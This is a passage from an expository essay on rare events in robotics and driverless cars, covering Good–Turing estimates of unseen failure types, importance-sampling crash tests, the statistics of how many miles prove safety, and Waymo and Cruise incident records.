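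The final policies also ran for much longer than any practice attempt. Attempts had time limits of 200 to 600 seconds, but Amin and colleagues report 13 hours of continuous espresso making and more than two hours of folding unfamiliar laundry in a new home. Physical Intelligence says the espresso run lasted from 5:30 a.m. to 11:30 p.m., which would be 18 hours. It also says the robot folded 50 items of laundry and assembled 59 boxes in a chocolate factory.

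The success rates come from separate timed attempts, so they don't measure how often the robot failed during these runs. If each espresso took the full 200 seconds, 13 hours would include 234 attempts, and a 90% success rate would mean about 23 failures. To run that long, the robot must be able to continue after a failed drink or have someone nearby to clear it up. The tasks are also repetitive, and each finished drink leaves the counter much as it was before, much like a reset. These runs are therefore weaker evidence about a single task that lasts all day.

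Two developments in 2026 made this kind of practice quicker or more widely useful. Xu and colleagues leave the large model unchanged and train only two small networks. One adjusts each chunk of actions the large model outputs, with a penalty for changing it too much, and the other estimates how well each chunk will turn out. Because the changes stay close to behaviour that already mostly works, a few hours of practice or less can be enough. On a difficult screw-insertion task, success rose from 20% to 65%, and the robot completed the hardest parts of some tasks up to three times as fast.

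Recap produced a separate specialist model for each task. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that a single general model, trained partly on the specialists' recorded attempts, matched their success rates and sometimes worked faster. Labels for speed and quality let the model also learn from slow or clumsy attempts, much as the advantage label does in Recap.

People still play a large part in training and use. Amin and colleagues relied on them to judge attempts, make corrections and reset the scene. According to Physical Intelligence, a company using its models to serve customers reported in February 2026 higher success rates with π0.6 and less fatigue among its remote intervention team.

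## Rare events in driving and robotics

Noise and human corrections prepare a policy for the consequences of its own errors, but not for outside events that never came up during data collection. Even a driverless car that holds its lane perfectly will meet something its training did not include if it drives long enough.

### Why new kinds of event keep turning up

Training data can lack rare events even if it comes from the same roads as the later driving. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Philip Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, compares this to a lottery. A million Powerball tickets almost certainly won't include a grand prize winner, because the odds are about 1 in 292 million, even though they come from the same lottery that awards the prize. Severe crashes are likewise too rare to appear in most driving data.

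The long tail is difficult because it contains so many kinds of rare event. A single kind would be manageable once someone noticed it. In slides for a NASA workshop, *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), Koopman compared two imaginary cases. In both, a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles on average, and its makers test it for a billion miles and fix everything they find.

| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
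|---|---|---|
| Average distance between surprises of the same kind | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Surprises during testing | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share of the kinds seen at least once | practically all | 1% |
| Average distance between surprises after the fixes | very long | 1.01 million miles |

In the second case, about a thousand fixes improve the car by 1%, so the next billion miles will bring about 990 more surprises, nearly all of kinds that nobody has seen. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) argues that this distribution could make it impossible to develop a safe car just by driving it and fixing each failure. The numbers are only illustrative, and Koopman puts a question mark in his slides after the suggestion that real roads have a heavy tail.

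A rare event can be an unusual combination of ordinary things. If a pedestrian is resting a hand on the pole of an ordinary stop sign, the car should stop, let the person cross and drive on. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". Any decent training set contains people, poles and stop signs, but it may not contain enough examples of them combined in these ways, because just twenty yes-or-no features of a scene give about a million combinations.

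### Estimating how much is still unseen

Koopman's two cases produce the same number of surprises in testing, so that number can't tell them apart. The number of kinds that occurred only once can. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters* (1953) and credited Alan Turing with its central formula. If someone catches N animals at random, and n₁ of the species in the sample turn up exactly once, then

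chance that the next animal belongs to a new species ≈ n₁/N

Suppose a warehouse robot calls for human help 50 times in a month. It dropped an item 18 times, found its path blocked 12 times, failed to read a label 7 times and jammed its gripper 5 times. The other 8 calls each had a cause that occurred only once. The chance that the next call has a new cause is about 8/50, or 16%. Operators could make the same estimate for a long run like the 13 hours of espresso making if they recorded the cause of every intervention.

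The formula works because the order of a random sample is arbitrary. Each of the 50 calls was equally likely to come last, and the last call would have had a new cause only if that cause appeared nowhere else in the list. This is true of 8 of the 50 calls, so the chance that the last call had a new cause is 8 in 50, and the chance for the 51st call is nearly the same.

In Koopman's second case, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises would be of a kind seen only once, so the estimated chance that the next surprise is of a new kind is 99%. In the first case, almost certainly no kind would be seen only once, and the estimate would be zero.

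The estimate of the unseen share is rough when there are few events. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), its worst-case mean squared error is about 0.62/N, where N is the number of events. That is a typical error of 11 percentage points for 50 events and 2.5 points for 1,000. The method also assumes independent draws from a population that doesn't change. A month of roadworks on one street breaks that assumption, because it fills the log with repeats and makes the unseen share look smaller than it is.

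The method also requires someone to decide what counts as a kind. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) extends it to estimate how much of a system's future operation will fall in states with fewer than some number of recorded examples. For wrist sensors that recognise what a person is doing, about 95% of operation fell in states with fewer than five examples when the data were divided finely, by movement intensity and sensor angle as well as activity. The figure was similar for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis. Both results could occur even if later use did not differ from the training data.

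The 95% figure does not predict failure, however. If a classifier is right 90% of the time and 95% of its cases are poorly covered, it must be right in at least 89% of those, even if it never errs elsewhere, so it evidently generalizes from similar states. The estimate is more informative when the events are failures or calls for help, since generalization did not work in those cases.

### Why rare events are hard to learn from

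Even a known kind of danger can be too rare to learn from efficiently, which Liu and Feng call the curse of rarity. A neural network is trained by computing how each example in a batch would change its parameters, then averaging those changes. Suppose one driving episode in a million is dangerous, and the changes from ordinary episodes cancel out on average. In a finite batch they don't cancel exactly, which leaves noise. A batch of 1,000 episodes has only about a 0.1% chance of containing a dangerous one, so the averaged change is usually only noise.

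Liu and Feng prove that counting the ordinary episodes as zero would leave the expected average unchanged and cut its variance by a factor of at least 1/p, where p is the share of dangerous episodes and 1/p is a million here. The theorem assumes that a dangerous episode would change the parameters about as much as an ordinary one, which is most plausible early in training. If dangerous episodes cause much larger changes, they stand out more and the gain is smaller.

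Examples of dangerous situations become harder to collect as driving software improves. If an update halves the number of these situations, engineers need twice as much driving to collect the same number of examples for the next update. Liu and Feng add that common techniques for unbalanced data work for ratios of up to about 1,000 to 1, while the ratio in driving often exceeds a million to 1.

Training only on the dangerous moments would help, but someone has to identify them. They must include near misses as well as crashes, so that the network can learn which actions avoid a crash. Liu and Feng also suggest using models with more general knowledge, which might reason about an unfamiliar danger from ordinary experience, as people do after fewer than 100 hours of driving lessons. Their other suggestion is roadside sensors, which could reduce the number of dangerous situations by showing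 the car what it cannot see, although the extra information can cause delays and sometimes leads to worse decisions.

Liu and Feng argue that the shape of the tail is not essential to their problem, and they are right that it can occur without one. The gust that topples the walking robot is a single kind of event, so engineers can simulate more gusts, but they can't simulate 100,000 kinds of event they have never seen.

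### Four failures on public roads

On 2 October 2023, a car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi ran into her, then dragged her underneath it while moving to reach a safer position. She survived with severe injuries. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) reconstructs the events from an investigation that Cruise commissioned. According to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), the software lost track of the pedestrian after the first impact and failed to detect her under the car, even though her legs were partly visible in a camera's view.

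In this rare combination of events, a safety routine caused further injury. The car could have avoided the dragging by waiting for a person to confirm that it was safe to move. The remote assistants seem to have known about the dragging almost immediately, but Cruise's crisis team worked it out only the next morning, and the company did not volunteer it to regulators. Cruise stopped operating on public roads in the following weeks.

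Waymo's cars had trouble with a much more ordinary situation, stopping for school buses. American drivers must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off with its red lights flashing. In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation after a Waymo car in Georgia failed to stop properly. By late November, the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations, according to *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from NHTSA to Waymo.

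Waymo installed new software between 5 and 17 November, but Austin officials counted at least three more school bus violations afterwards (The Washington Times, 2025). In December the company recalled 3,067 vehicles for the update. It considered its recent fixes sufficient and refused to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). By mid-January the Austin total had reached 24, Ekbatani (2026) reported in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has included the most recent incident, on 12 January, in an investigation.

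The update did not eliminate the problem, but we can't tell from these counts how much it helped without also knowing how many stopped buses the cars met. Koopman cites the case as evidence that retraining can fail, and suspects that mistakes are harder to correct when a single network learns the whole driving task, though the cause remains unsettled. Koopman calls any situation that is under-represented in the training data an edge case, even if it is common on the road. Almost every driving mistake fits that definition, so calling this one an edge case does little to explain why the cars kept passing stopped buses.

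On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Fortune (2025) reported that Waymo cars stopped in front of intersections or in the middle of them, and that the company suspended service. The cars had a rule to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, and they got through more than 7,000 of them that day. But they sometimes sent requests for confirmation to a remote assistant, and so many requests came at once that a backlog built up. The company promised to improve how its software handles power cuts, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025).

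Testing one car at thousands of dark traffic lights on different days would not have revealed this problem. If 20 requests arrive each minute and assistants can answer only 10, 600 are waiting after an hour, even if every car follows its instructions correctly. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society also noted that some of the cars were blocking each other, which is hard for a system that treats each car separately to resolve. Calculations that treat failures as independent, such as the one using a constant hazard rate for gusts, can therefore badly underestimate the chance of many failures at once.

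In the latest case, on 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways after three of them entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. A separate incident involved Highway Patrol vehicles on Highway 280. According to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026), the department said such incursions had continued despite an earlier restriction and corrective steps after similar incidents in May. The order applies only to California, despite that headline, but Waymo extended the pause to its other markets with freeway rides. It had offered these rides in five areas, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). The cars kept running on city streets.

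Construction closures are common, although their layouts vary a great deal. Unlike a group of human drivers, cars in a fleet run the same software and are likely to misread the same scene in the same way. A mistake can therefore recur until someone intervenes, as when three cars entered the same closure. Waymo had had several months since the May incidents to correct this mistake.

### Making rare events common in tests

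Engineers don't have to wait for a dangerous event if they can make it happen in a simulator. They may simply look for situations in which the car crashes, but that doesn't tell them how often it would crash in normal traffic. Importance sampling can answer that question too. The simulator produces dangerous episodes far more often than they occur naturally, and the calculation gives each one a correspondingly smaller weight:

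estimated crash rate = (1/n) × sum over all n tests of [crash × P(x)/q(x)]

Here "crash" is 1 if the test ended in a crash and 0 otherwise, P(x) is the probability of episode x in natural traffic, and q(x) is its probability in the simulator.

Suppose another car cuts in dangerously in one of every 10,000 natural episodes, and the tested car crashes in 1% of those cases and never otherwise. The true crash rate is one in a million. If the simulator produces a cut-in in half of its episodes, each crash has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. In 10,000 tests there will be about 5,000 cut-ins and 50 crashes, and the estimate is 50 × 0.0002/10,000, which is again one in a million. Seeing 50 crashes in natural traffic would take 50 million episodes.

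Importance sampling gets harder as episodes get longer. An episode's weight is the product of the probability ratios at every step, so small changes at each of hundreds of steps multiply into very different weights. A few episodes with huge weights then dominate the estimate.

Feng, Sun and colleagues avoid this in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023) by letting the surrounding cars drive naturally almost all the time. At selected moments, a neural network sets the probability that the most threatening of these cars makes a dangerous manoeuvre, such as cutting in.

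The curse of rarity also affects that network, because crashes are rare in its own training. Feng and colleagues therefore delete every step where a crash is impossible within about the next second, and join the remaining steps together. In one preliminary task, finding situations that make the car crash, this removed 99.3% of the steps. The network then learned to cause crashes, while an otherwise identical one trained on all the data made no progress.

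For the full method, they counted the tests needed to estimate the crash rate to within about 30%:

| Test | Natural traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 metres | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 kilometres | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
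| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

In the last two rows, a real car drove on an empty track and reacted to simulated traffic. On the short two-lane highway, the tested car crashed about 20,000 times as often as in natural traffic, but after reweighting, the total crash rate and the mix of crash types matched those in natural traffic. Most 400-metre episodes contained no critical moment and could be left out entirely. Nearly all 25-kilometre episodes contained one, but 99.8% of the steps were still irrelevant, which is encouraging for longer runs.

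An adversary that learns to cause more crashes can still give a misleading estimate of the crash rate. When Feng and colleagues collected training data using the adversary's current behaviour, crashes became more frequent but the estimated crash rate was too low. The adversary probably concentrated on the kinds of crash it had already found and rarely produced others. Collecting the data with a fixed, more varied behaviour solved the problem.

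### Hazards that nobody modelled

Koopman objects in his slides that simulation "Only tests things you have thought of!" Importance sampling has the same limitation, because its estimate is right on average only if the simulator can produce every episode that could end in a crash. A hazard missing from the simulator adds nothing to the estimate, however many tests engineers run. When Feng and colleagues call their estimate unbiased, they mean that it agrees with their simulation of natural traffic.

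They acknowledge that their tests mainly cover road layout and moving objects, two of the six layers in a standard scheme for describing driving scenarios. The other layers include weather and temporary changes such as roadworks, and they suggest that more data could extend the method to these. That would help with construction closures, but a simulator would be much less likely to include a pedestrian trapped under the car, or a queue of remote assistance requests during a power cut, before the first such incident.

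It is also hard to define in advance what the car should do. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) gives the example of a car that runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck approaching from behind. Whether running the light is correct depends on whom it endangers. The paper therefore estimates the probability that a continuous measure of danger, such as the time left before a collision, crosses a threshold in normal traffic. This removes the need to list correct actions, but it still requires a realistic model of traffic.

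Simulation is therefore best at measuring how a car copes with known hazards. Judging how many hazards are still unknown requires records from real operation, and the Good–Turing estimate is one way to do it. If a company simulates every kind of failure in its log, and a third of the entries are of a kind seen only once, it should expect about a third of its next failures to be of kinds the simulator doesn't include.

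A car also has to respond to hazards that nobody predicted. Koopman's slides describe one approach, in which a separate, simpler program triggers a safety response if the car is leaving a region of safe operation, such as a safe range of speeds. This program doesn't need a list of everything that could go wrong, but its response can also be wrong, as the Cruise accident showed. Driverless taxi companies also rely on remote assistants, but the car has to detect when it needs help, and Koopman points out that learned systems tend to be overconfident in situations they were not trained for.

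## How many miles show that a driverless car is safe

A driverless car's ability to handle rare events, known or unknown, should eventually show in its crash rate on real roads. But serious crashes are so rare that measuring their rate can take hundreds of millions of miles.

### The rule of three

Say a car has a constant hazard rate, like the robot that fell at random gusts, with a chance λ of a fatal crash in every mile. Its chance of driving n miles without one is

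(1 − λ)ⁿ ≈ e^(−λn)

This chance is 5% when λn is 2.996, or about 3. If the true rate were above 3/n, the car would drive n miles without a fatal crash less than 5% of the time. So after n miles without a fatal crash, we can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this calculation to driverless cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance driverless cars would have to cover without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

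The 95% means that a car that is too dangerous would fail this test at least 95% of the time. The probability that a car that passes is safe also depends on how safe it was likely to be before the test. Many safe cars would also fail. At the human rate, 275 million miles include three deaths on average. A car with half that rate has only a 22% chance of covering the distance without a death, and a car with a tenth of that rate has a 74% chance. If one death occurs, supporting the same claim takes about 435 million miles in total.

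Estimating a death rate takes many more miles than showing that it is below a limit. For a count of x random events, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96/√x of the count. A 20% margin therefore requires (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the death rate of human drivers.

It takes about as long to show that a car is 20% safer than human drivers, because a difference that small could easily be due to chance. In 5 billion miles, human drivers would average about 54 deaths and the safer car about 43. That gap of 11 is just large enough for 95% confidence, but in half of all such trials chance would make the gap smaller. Raising the chance of detecting the difference to 80% takes 11 billion miles. For a car that is only 5% safer, Kalra and Paddock estimate that it takes 215 billion miles.

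| What the miles have to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate is at most the human one, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20% improvement, with an 80% chance of success | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A large improvement is much easier to prove. If a driverless car has 80% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers, a test of 580 million miles has about an 87% chance of showing that it is safer, because the car can have up to two deaths and still pass.

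### What the cars have done since

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving could not show that driverless cars were safe before the public started using them. At the time, Google's 55 cars had driven 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Google's project later became Waymo. When Waymo was giving 50,000 rides a week, Koopman estimated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that it would still need perhaps 20 years without a death to show that it was no worse than an average American driver.

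By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. About 50 million of those came in the last three months, judging by the total that Waymo (2026) gave for the end of March. Kalra and Paddock's hundred cars would have needed more than two years to drive those 50 million miles. Their formulas were correct, but Waymo's fleet grew far beyond the size they assumed. Waymo collected these miles while running a taxi service, so the total doesn't contradict their conclusion about proving safety in advance.

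Waymo compares its crashes per million miles with those of human drivers in the same cities, regardless of who was at fault:

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Chance can't explain differences this large. The percentages imply about 183 injury crashes, compared with 1,024 expected at the human rate. Random variation in a count of 183 would put the reduction between 79% and 85%. For crashes causing serious injury or death, the count is only about 3, compared with 58 expected, which gives a range of 85% to 99%. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed company study of the first 56.7 million miles, found the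 largest reduction in crashes between vehicles at intersections. Those with injuries were 96% less frequent than the human benchmark, with a confidence interval of 87% to 99%.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that American insurers fund, made its own comparison with human drivers in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). Until 2025, companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage to the federal government, whereas human drivers report only about half of their crashes to the police. To make the reports comparable, the researchers read the companies' crash descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Only 22% of 736 crashes met that standard, even counting the doubtful cases. Of these, 64 involved a Waymo car without a driver.

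Over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, this gave Waymo 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. For crashes with injuries it was 81% lower. The cities differed considerably:

| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
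| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |

Waymo had two crashes in 555,000 miles in Austin, too few to tell whether it was safer than human drivers there. Its true crash rate could have been anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times as high. In San Francisco, where it had 25 crashes, its true rate could have been anywhere from 4% to 58% below the human rate, allowing for random variation.

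IIHS's analysis is independent of Waymo's, but it depends on Waymo's own mileage figures and crash descriptions. Its conclusions also cover only Waymo. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), other companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

### Disputes over the human benchmark

These percentages can vary more with the human crash rate used as the benchmark than with the driverless cars' crash rate. In Waymo's analysis, its cars had between 0.52 and 0.86 injury crashes per million miles across five cities, while the human rate ranged from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues put the human injury-crash rate in San Francisco at 1.27 per million miles.

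Part of the gap comes from the choice of roads. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of a city where its cars drive most, which are often dense areas with many crashes. IIHS used whole urban areas, so its San Francisco figure includes Oakland and other places that Waymo didn't serve at the time.

Under-reporting accounts for another part. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for an estimated 32% of injury crashes that drivers don't report to the police. IIHS instead removed minor crashes from the driverless record. Waymo acknowledges that this national estimate of 32% may not fit its cities and that the estimate's uncertainty is hard to calculate. Without Waymo's adjustment, the human rate in its table would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56, and the reduction from 82% to 74%.

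The airbag comparison is more reliable in this respect because Waymo made no such adjustment to it, and it still shows an 82% reduction. It is also not biased by empty cars. In IIHS's sample, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody inside, which leaves fewer people to injure, but an airbag deploys whether or not anyone is in the car.

Waymo's figure is lower than the human one even in a deliberately unfavourable comparison. Waymo's own count for San Francisco, which includes merely alleged injuries, gives 0.67, about 47% below IIHS's low human figure of 1.27. This is only a rough check, because the two figures cover different years and use different definitions. But the choice of benchmark seems to affect how large the benefit is, and probably not whether there is one.

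The mix of driving is harder to correct for. Both comparisons leave out freeways, but neither adjusts for the time of day. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS sample happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, so slower roads might explain some of the difference. But a larger share of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, when driving is more dangerous. The cities also get hardly any snow. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it doesn't show that the car is better than a sober, attentive person.

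A car that brakes unexpectedly could cause crashes in which someone else appears to be at fault. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes with an injury or an airbag deployment between August 2025 and March 2026, and in 48 of them another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Counting all crashes, regardless of fault, includes any that the car caused this way. Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo cars 40% less often than into the back of human-driven ones, although the confidence interval just includes no difference.

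Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) argues that nobody knows yet, partly because driverless cars make mistakes that people wouldn't, such as driving into floodwater. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replies that how often the cars behave dangerously matters more than how strange their mistakes look. This reply is convincing for injuries on city streets, because the crash count already includes any strange mistake that hurt someone. But a count of past injuries is much less useful for predicting a new failure that affects many cars at once.

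### What the record shows about deaths

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same cities had 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes in 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million. This rate is higher than 1.09 partly because it counts every vehicle in a crash. In 50 million miles, human drivers would average 1.1 involvements and would have none about a third of the time. Having no fatal crashes was therefore only weak evidence that Waymo's cars were less likely than human drivers to be in one.

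Waymo's longer record includes deaths, so the rule of three no longer applies to it. In January 2025, a speeding Tesla hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and a man died, according to the incident tracker Humanoid Liability. That September, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a turning Waymo and died after landing in the path of another car, according to Understanding AI.

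If these were the only fatal crashes up to June 2026, Waymo had two in 271 million miles. At IIHS's rate for human drivers, people would have about six over that distance, and would have two or fewer about 6% of the time. This suggests that Waymo's cars are involved in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers, but the result just misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and one more fatal crash would weaken it considerably. In August, *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026) reported a later crash in which another vehicle struck a pedestrian and threw them into a Waymo's path.

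Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it does not report them separately. Its 95% reduction in crashes with a serious injury or death cannot be used as an estimate for deaths alone, because it is based on only about three Waymo crashes. Those may well include the two fatal ones, in which case the reduction in deaths could be much smaller than 95%.

People can also draw opposite conclusions from such small numbers. A report from Hunter College and the advocacy group Open Plans put Waymo's rate of crashes with a death or serious injury at 1.5 times that of New York's ride-hail drivers. The newsletter Changing Lanes objects that one incident makes up a third of the evidence. If that means the evidence is three crashes, random variation alone would allow a ratio from about 0.3 to 4.4, so the report doesn't show that Waymo is more dangerous.

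Waymo also cites simulations of fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of the crashes when it took the place of the driver who started them, and 82% when it took the place of the other driver. This result is encouraging, but the simulations cover only crashes that people have had, and a driverless car may have fatal crashes of other kinds.

### Shared faults, new software and new roads

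The formulas assume that every mile is an independent trial with the same chance of failure. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) accepts this as a workable approximation in many cases but acknowledges that it may not hold.

Miles are not independent if a shared fault can make many cars crash together. Suppose crashes always come in groups of five. If the average rate is still λ crashes per mile, groups occur at a rate of λ/5 per mile, so a long clean record is much more likely. The upper bound on the crash rate after n clean miles rises from 3/n to 15/n, and the distance required rises from 275 million miles to 1.4 billion. The power cut that stranded Waymo cars across San Francisco shows that cars in a fleet can share a problem, although the crash record so far doesn't suggest that injuries come in groups.

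A more difficult objection is that every software update resets the count of miles to zero, because different software drove the earlier miles. Waymo combines all versions in its statistics, partly because splitting the miles would make each comparison less precise. It points out that researchers study other safety technology this way too, for instance by combining data on emergency braking systems from several manufacturers.

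The objection is more serious for fatal crashes than for injury crashes. Waymo's fleet now drives about 17 million miles a month. If each version ran for one month, it would have about 11 injury crashes at Waymo's average rate, compared with about 64 for human drivers over the same distance. That is enough to judge each version separately. But a month without a fatal crash would show only that the death rate was below about 18 per 100 million miles, which is 16 times the human average.

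Combining data from different software versions can also hide a bad version. If the latest month's software had four times the usual rate of injury crashes, the reduction over all 271 million miles would fall only from 82% to 79%. A worse record is easier to detect over a longer stretch. Waymo reported the same 82% reduction in injury crashes at 170 million miles as it now does at 271 million. If the reduction had been only 60% over the 101 million miles in between, the total would have dropped to about 74%.

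The same problem arises when the cars move to new roads. Waymo has had no crashes with a serious injury or death in 8.6 million miles in Atlanta, which its table shows as a 100% reduction. But human drivers would average only about 1.9 such crashes over that distance, and would have none 15% of the time. The comparison excludes the freeways that California has now closed to Waymo's driverless cars, so a good record on city streets is weak evidence of safety there.

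### Adding what engineers already know

The rule of three uses only the miles driven and ignores anything already known about the car. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) proposed a way to include earlier evidence, and the 2020 paper extends that method. The earlier evidence could come from simulations, the record of similar systems, or checks on a simple backup system that brings the car to a safe stop.

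A Bayesian calculation starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and updates it as the car drives more miles. Zhao and colleagues argue that engineers can rarely justify a complete prior. When failures are very rare, the result depends heavily on the prior's exact shape, so a convenient choice can make a car look safer than the evidence warrants. Their method requires only a limited statement, such as 90% confidence that the car has reached its design goal. It then uses the prior that fits this statement and gives the least favourable answer.

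If the car has had no fatal crashes, the least favourable prior allows for only two possible rates. Either the car just meets the design goal, ε, or it is just worse than the required rate, p. A confidence of 90% means odds of 9 to 1 that it meets the goal, and 95% means odds of 19 to 1. Each clean mile multiplies the odds by about e^(p−ε), so

miles needed ≈ ln(required odds / starting odds)/(p − ε)

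Zhao and colleagues set p at the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and ε at a hundredth of that. Starting from 90% confidence, the car needs 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. Starting from 10%, it needs 476 million, about 1.7 times their figure.

The saving comes almost entirely from the starting confidence, since the 69 million miles raise it only from 90% to 95%. A regulator would therefore have to decide whether engineers had good reason to be 90% sure that their car was a hundred times safer than human drivers. Waymo's record suggests that this goal is unrealistic if it counts every fatal crash regardless of fault. At a hundredth of the human rate, the chance of two or more fatal crashes in 271 million miles would be well under 1%. A company could count only crashes its car causes, but it would then need a human benchmark that did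 the same.

A single death also adds far more miles to the distance needed under this method. By Zhao and colleagues' formula, the distance rises from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, while under the standard calculation it rises only from 275 million to 435 million. The engineers don't specify how safe a car that meets the goal might be, and Zhao and colleagues set the limit at one death in 10¹⁵ miles. In the least favourable case, any car that meets the goal is that safe, so one death is overwhelming evidence that this car doesn't meet it.

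The 2020 paper also gives an answer to the objection about updates. It assumes that the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, and that engineers have some confidence that the new version is at least as safe:

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further clean miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

An update doesn't have to reset the count, but the old miles carry over in full only if there is no doubt that the new version is no worse. If the engineers are 80% confident of that, the new version needs more miles than the old one did from the start, because they were 90% sure that the old version met its design goal and can say only that the new one is probably no worse.

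Past a certain point, more clean miles with the old version make the new one harder to approve. The engineers allow for the possibility that the old version is nearly perfect and the new one isn't good enough, and a very long clean record for the old version makes this more likely. The result comes from a deliberately worst-case calculation, so it is no reason to discard a good record.

Small doubts also add up over a series of updates. If engineers are 99% sure that each update didn't make the car worse, and the doubts are independent, then after 50 updates they can be only about 61% sure that none of them did. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) cites newer methods for carrying evidence across a change, and others that don't require independent tests. These methods can make the reasoning more rigorous, but engineers still need evidence that each change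 was safe.

### Failure rates too low to measure

Aviation engineers faced a more extreme version of this problem decades earlier. For software that keeps an aircraft in the air, a common target was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing that software meets this target takes 3 billion failure-free hours, or 342 years with a thousand copies running day and night. Ricky Butler and George Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no practical amount of testing could show this.

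One possible way to reduce the testing is to have several teams write the same program separately and let the versions outvote one that fails. If the versions failed independently, the combined system could be far more reliable than any one of them. But programmers can make the same mistakes, and Butler and Finelli argued that establishing independence at such low failure rates would take as much testing as showing that a single program is that reliable.

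Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini came to a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), and gave a simple way to see how little a clean record promises. Suppose someone starts with no reason to favour any failure rate over another. After n hours without a failure, the probability of another m hours without one is

n/(n + m)

When m = n, this is one half, so a system that has run for a year without failing has an even chance of running for another year. Its chance of running for another ten is 1 in 11. By the same formula, a car that has driven 50 million miles without a failure has an even chance of driving another 50 million. Waymo's cars had driven about that far without a fatal crash by the end of 2024, and the crash in San Francisco came less than three weeks later.

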